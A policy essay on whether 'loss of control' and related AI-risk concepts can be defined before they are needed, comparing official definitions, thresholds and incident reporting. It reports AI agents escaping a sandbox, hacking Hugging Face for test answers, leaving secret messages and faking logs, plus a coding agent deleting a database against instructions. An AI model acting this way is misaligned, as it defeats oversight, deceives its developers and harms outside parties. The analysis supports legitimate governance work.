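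In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay has no legal force, but officials read Qiushi as a guide to the Party's thinking. It used "intelligence explosion" in the same sense Good had 61 years earlier.

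## Can usable concepts for AI risks be built before they are needed?

People who want to prepare concepts for the dangers of AI in advance usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. In a crisis, governments reach for concepts they already have.
2. People can describe AI dangers well enough before they happen.
3. A concept built early keeps its meaning until somebody needs it.
4. Building it does little harm.

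An early concept helps only if the first three premises all hold. If each independently had an even chance of holding, the concept would help one time in eight, so building it would be worthwhile only if its benefit when it helped were more than eight times the harm of building it. The argument can therefore work despite considerable doubt about those premises, but only if the harm is small.

### Do governments use what they already have?

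The pandemic cases support the first premise. In 2020, officials and journalists took the idea of flattening the curve from guidance written in 2007. After the anthrax letters, the American government bought the smallpox vaccine that Dark Winter's organisers had wanted.

But governments also create concepts after a disaster. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares safety rules in several industries and finds that formal limits on risk often came only after an accident that harmed the public. The United States first adopted safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. Preparing early matters less if a government can do the work in two years, but engineers already knew a lot about how dams fail, and two years is a long wait when AI changes every few months.

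This premise had its first large test in AI in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company ran the models in a "sandbox", an isolated system whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own testing.

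California already had the concept of "loss of control" in its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires companies to report some such cases. On 10 August, a state emergency official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Officials used the existing concept, as the premise predicts, but it did not cover the breach.

### How well can people describe a danger in advance?

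Terms coined before anyone had seen the harm have a mixed record. Molina and Rowland identified the right gases eleven years before a British team reported the ozone hole, although they expected the ozone loss elsewhere. Drexler's "grey goo" described machines that nobody has built. Scientists still disagree about "nuclear winter" because they don't know how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere.

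AI forecasters got the outline of the attack on Hugging Face right. The company wrote that the attack "matches the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting", in which AI agents, systems that take many steps by themselves, do the hacking. The details were stranger than the forecasts. METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

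A law needs more than an outline because it has to state in advance which events count. California's legislators required reports when a model that had escaped control killed or injured someone, but this breakout hurt nobody. Drafters could avoid some of this difficulty if they defined the danger by what operators can no longer do, such as stop the model, instead of guessing what a runaway model might damage.

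### Will the concept keep its meaning?

"Superintelligence" had roughly one meaning among specialists for 28 years, then gained a second within days when the renaming order applied it to all existing AI. The most stable terms were those tied to a measuring instrument, such as the Dobson unit, which measures the same thing now as it did when scientists found the ozone hole.

"Control" is an everyday word for something no instrument measures, so the risk that its meaning will drift is a serious objection to early concepts for AI. Supporters of early concepts can reply that a legal definition fixes a term's meaning even if newspapers use it loosely, and that legislators can revise the definition as the technology changes. Under *California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces online, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027. But the required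 review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It omits "critical safety incident", the definition that officials applied to the OpenAI breach.

A definition can also go out of date even if its meaning stays the same. In ten years, the law's figure of 10²⁶ training operations may no longer pick out the most dangerous models.

### What harm can an early concept do?

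False alarms cause some of the harm, as when governments cut pandemic budgets after the 2009 outbreak seemed mild. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warns that "crying wolf" by announcing a loss of control whenever a model misbehaves may lead the public to see the whole danger as speculation.

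A narrow definition does the opposite harm by giving false comfort. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security". The law he signed a year later had that weakness. Anyone who knew that companies had to report a loss of control might have assumed that the state would learn of a breakout from those reports.

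Warnings can also attract people who find the danger appealing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was largely a warning, and companies later made superintelligence their goal. They had strong commercial reasons to build more powerful models anyway, so the word probably made little difference.

The best defence of the fourth premise is that most of the cost comes from public alarms and large purchases, not from definitions. The swine flu campaigns of 1976 and 2009 were expensive because governments bought vaccine, whereas officials can quietly write and rehearse a definition for very little money. This defence addresses false alarms better than false comfort, since a bad definition can mislead people even if little was spent on it.

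### Three definitions of "loss of control"

"Loss of control" is a good test of the argument because governments began writing it into official documents before any severe case had occurred. Other industries' uses of the phrase offered little help. Stix and colleagues found that in nuclear engineering it can refer to a runaway chain reaction or missing radioactive material, and in aviation to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. None of these meanings allows for a machine that might resist the people trying to regain control.

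The three main official texts differ in what they require:

- The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 describes scenarios in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". That wording left it unclear whether control that people could regain only at enormous cost counted as lost. Later wording includes such cases.
- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists loss of control among the four risks that they must always assess.
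- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, never defines the phrase. It makes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" a reportable incident.

The California law also counts a model "evading the control" of its developer as a possible route to catastrophe, but only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that escaped, destroyed $900 million of property and injured nobody would therefore probably not be reportable as a loss of control.

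Two real events show how much the definitions differ. Stix and colleagues describe an AI coding system that deleted a company's entire production database in 2025, although its user had told it not to change anything. The table adds the OpenAI breach and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which defines loss of control to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or beyond its intended scope.

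| Definition | Deleted database, 2025 | OpenAI breach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | no, people easily regained control | no, people stopped the attack |
| EU code of practice | yes | yes |
| California's reportable incident | no, nobody was hurt | no, according to state officials |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | yes | yes |

Apart from the state officials' view of the breach, these answers come from reading the wording, and a lawyer could dispute some of them. For example, KQED reported that California's law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. But the exclusion in the text covers only one type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and only if the developer designed the test to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the faked logs might have counted as an incident if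 they also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The official testified before late August, when METR and Redwood published their findings. In September, the emergency office still told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI had described the breach in similar terms, as an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The EU code lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks, but the breach involved both.

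### Is "loss of control" a usable concept?

"Loss of control" fails the first part of the test for a usable concept because people following different official texts would disagree about whether the same event counts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly finds that neither the Californian law nor the EU code defines the phrase fully enough for consistent oversight.

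The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) lists plausible signs of loss of control, including models that deceive evaluators, change code to avoid shutdown or manipulate operators. It describes loss of control as a gradual erosion of oversight, and adds that people often dismiss such behaviour in products as "glitches". OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, but it did not treat this as a reason to stop, and the breach happened in July.

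Stix and colleagues tried to supply the missing measure of size. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of losing control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to cost in dollars. Each scenario got a score for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the harm:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The last number, $550 trillion, is roughly the cost they assign to human extinction, so extinction scores about 100. A loss of $1.4 billion, which they adapted from an American threshold for national emergencies, scores 62. Anything below that score is a "deviation". Above it is "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, and at the top is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent.

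The scale is useful for distinguishing a deleted database from the end of humanity. But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so the two scores are always equal and the graph effectively has one dimension. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scored 71. The events of 2026 so far seem to belong among the deviations, for which the researchers had no concrete scenario to plot.

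The concept's weakest part is its link to action. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The EU code requires companies to repeat their assessments and safeguards until the risk is acceptable. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting where companies use a system, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. These precautions are sensible, but none specifies who must shut down a model or what warning sign would require it.

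*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* offers a more practical definition for AI systems that companies use internally. People lose control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to a company's code. An inspector could test much of this by asking a company to halt its agents and undo a day of their work.

### Capability thresholds

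A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon to a beginner, at which a developer promises stronger safeguards or a pause. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that includes their thresholds. According to METR, the commitments in the framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. One fine is therefore at most 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

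Behrens and Özcan show how differently older industries use thresholds. The American nuclear regulator requires operators to keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. A hundred reactors exactly at that limit would have about one such accident a century. France sets the limit ten times lower, and Britain relies more on asking operators to show they have reduced risks as far as practicable. In all three countries the government decides what is acceptable, and inspectors check. AI companies mostly choose their own thresholds, and these usually describe what a model can do, not how likely an accident is.

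Some evidence suggests that thresholds lead to safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. Promises to pause development have held up less well. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to stop development if they approached certain limits. Companies seem willing to keep a commitment that is somewhat inconvenient, but not one that would let competitors overtake them.

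### Incident definitions in use

Europe's reporting rule has produced reports. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although the rules do not require an independent investigation. It also reported an earlier takeover of a dormant German wiki by its agents, which used the site to send each other messages. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", but the European Commission would not say when it received the report on the takeover, which happened in the spring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It is uncertain whether the rule covers such events, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, as Küsters discusses in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*.

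GovAI's main criticism is that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, companies and government testers rather than through the reporting rules. The example seems to have been more useful than the definitions. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once the OpenAI breach became public, developers quickly found similar, previously undisclosed incidents at other companies. Public pressure may explain some of this, but it is also easier to search old logs after seeing a clear case of what to look for.

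The White House responded in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when the practice copy of the site failed to load. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and a Pentagon official began designing a process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies were still deciding at the end of November how, when and what to report.

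Matias and Zhang think rules limited to frontier models will miss an important part of the danger. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The company that trained such a model may never learn what other people's copies have done.

### A severity scale like the nuclear one

In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale, which rates events from 1 to 7. Each step is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7, and Three Mile Island is rated 5.

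The scale cleverly treats harm as only one of three criteria. Raters also consider damage to the barriers inside a plant and the loss of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that stop one fault from becoming an accident. An event that hurts nobody can therefore reach level 3 if almost every safeguard failed.

The AI incident scales in use mostly rate harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types, including physical, financial and psychological harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model assigns the ratings from published reports. One stated limitation is that the tracker cannot capture harm that builds up over many events, such as job losses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also runs an incident monitor. An AI-generated entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classified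 the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which overstates the importance of a website for AI developers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to the nuclear model, because its highest level, 5, describes failed control mechanisms as well as large-scale harm. A defence-in-depth rating would suit the OpenAI breach, because the company had turned off its filters, the sandbox failed, and only the victim's own defence finally worked.

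The nuclear scale gave governments a common way to announce accidents, but there is little evidence that it made reactors safer. Its early ratings are also only as accurate as the information available at the time. Japan rated Fukushima at 4 on the first day, 5 a week later and 7 after a month.

### Glossaries and exercises

In 2023 the European Union and the United States published a first joint list of 65 AI terms. The United States and China appear to have no such official list, although both now talk about keeping AI under human control. American and Chinese experts took nearly two decades of meetings to produce a nuclear glossary, so an AI version would have to be written much faster to be useful. Writing one could at least require each side to define "control".

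Exercises test whether people can use a definition under pressure. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran one on AI security incidents with companies and other agencies. After a second exercise that autumn, it published a guide to sharing information. No public evidence links either exercise to a better response in 2026. The pandemic record suggests that exercises are good at finding gaps, but that governments often don't fill them. Taiwan's hospitals, which practised repeatedly, are the best example of exercises that helped.

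### Was summer 2026 a "risk awareness moment"?

AI policy researchers use "risk awareness moment" to mean a point after which the relevant people are worried enough about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. These people might be the public, a few ministers or the heads of AI companies, and the measures might include strict limits on training or an international treaty.

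"Warning shot" suggests one sudden event, while a risk awareness moment might follow a series of failures, a film or a steady run of alarming results. People who use the concept also list reasons such a moment might fail to bring about change: there may be too little time, leaders may think the benefits justify the danger, or rival governments may not trust each other. Deliberately hastening such a moment could also create excitement that attracts reckless developers.

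Before the OpenAI breach, some experts had expected politicians to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI." Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the breach was that event. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown, and OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53. But by the end of November, Washington had demanded disclosure and had not adopted any of the extreme measures.

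It is almost impossible to decide whether that summer qualifies, because the definition requires only that extreme measures be possible. Kingdon's policy windows have the same weakness. The concept would be easier to test if researchers said beforehand which polls, votes or public commitments would show that a moment had arrived.

### What if AI is a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power because their owners had to redesign buildings and work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of invention, so institutions will have time to learn from small accidents. They prefer familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and strong cyber defences,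 to policies built around superintelligence.

If they are right, governments need few new concepts. The OpenAI breach partly supports their view, since unauthorised access to computers is already a crime and the victim stopped the attack with its own security tools. Texas and Congress likewise dealt with deepfakes by adapting familiar kinds of law. But the breach happened inside a laboratory, with a model the company had not released, so slow adoption by the rest of society gave no protection. Their argument is stronger for effects on jobs and public services than for accidents during development.

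### Do the metaphors mislead regulators?

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that AI's vocabulary distorts law as well as public opinion. "Hallucination" suggests a mind that normally perceives the truth and has briefly lost touch with it. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so the word makes that process seem more reliable than it is. Sinha objects similarly to "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted a critic who thought "rogue" and "loss of human control" led to "groupthink", because the models were pursuing a task people had given them.

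The objection matters because saying a model "went rogue" makes the people who turned off its filters seem less responsible. But OpenAI had told its models to hack a test, not another company, and its staff did not stop them. A definition based on whether people can constrain, audit, reverse and halt a system describes that failure without attributing motives to the model. It also covers ordinary faults, which Stix and colleagues think could lead to a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment. The metaphors are therefore a good reason to redefine the concept, but not to drop it.

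### Do climate and nuclear comparisons transfer?

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, recommends comparing AI with climate change but lists the comparison's limits. Scientists can measure warming objectively but have no equivalent measure of AI risk. Climate campaigners can point to new wind farms, whereas success in AI safety often means that nothing happened. Clean energy can now beat fossil fuels on price, but safe AI may never be cheaper than unsafe AI. AI is also likely to move faster, so the decades that governments spent agreeing on a temperature limit are a poor model.

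Other differences favour AI. According to the essay, safety measures are likely to cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system, and many AI developers openly acknowledge the danger, whereas few people in the oil industry did. This second advantage is smaller than it looked in 2023, because several of these developers have since weakened their promises to pause.

AI risks are harder to quantify than nuclear ones. An engineer can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, recorded over thousands of reactor-years of operation. Nobody has such data for new AI models, which, unlike pumps, may also look for ways around safety systems.
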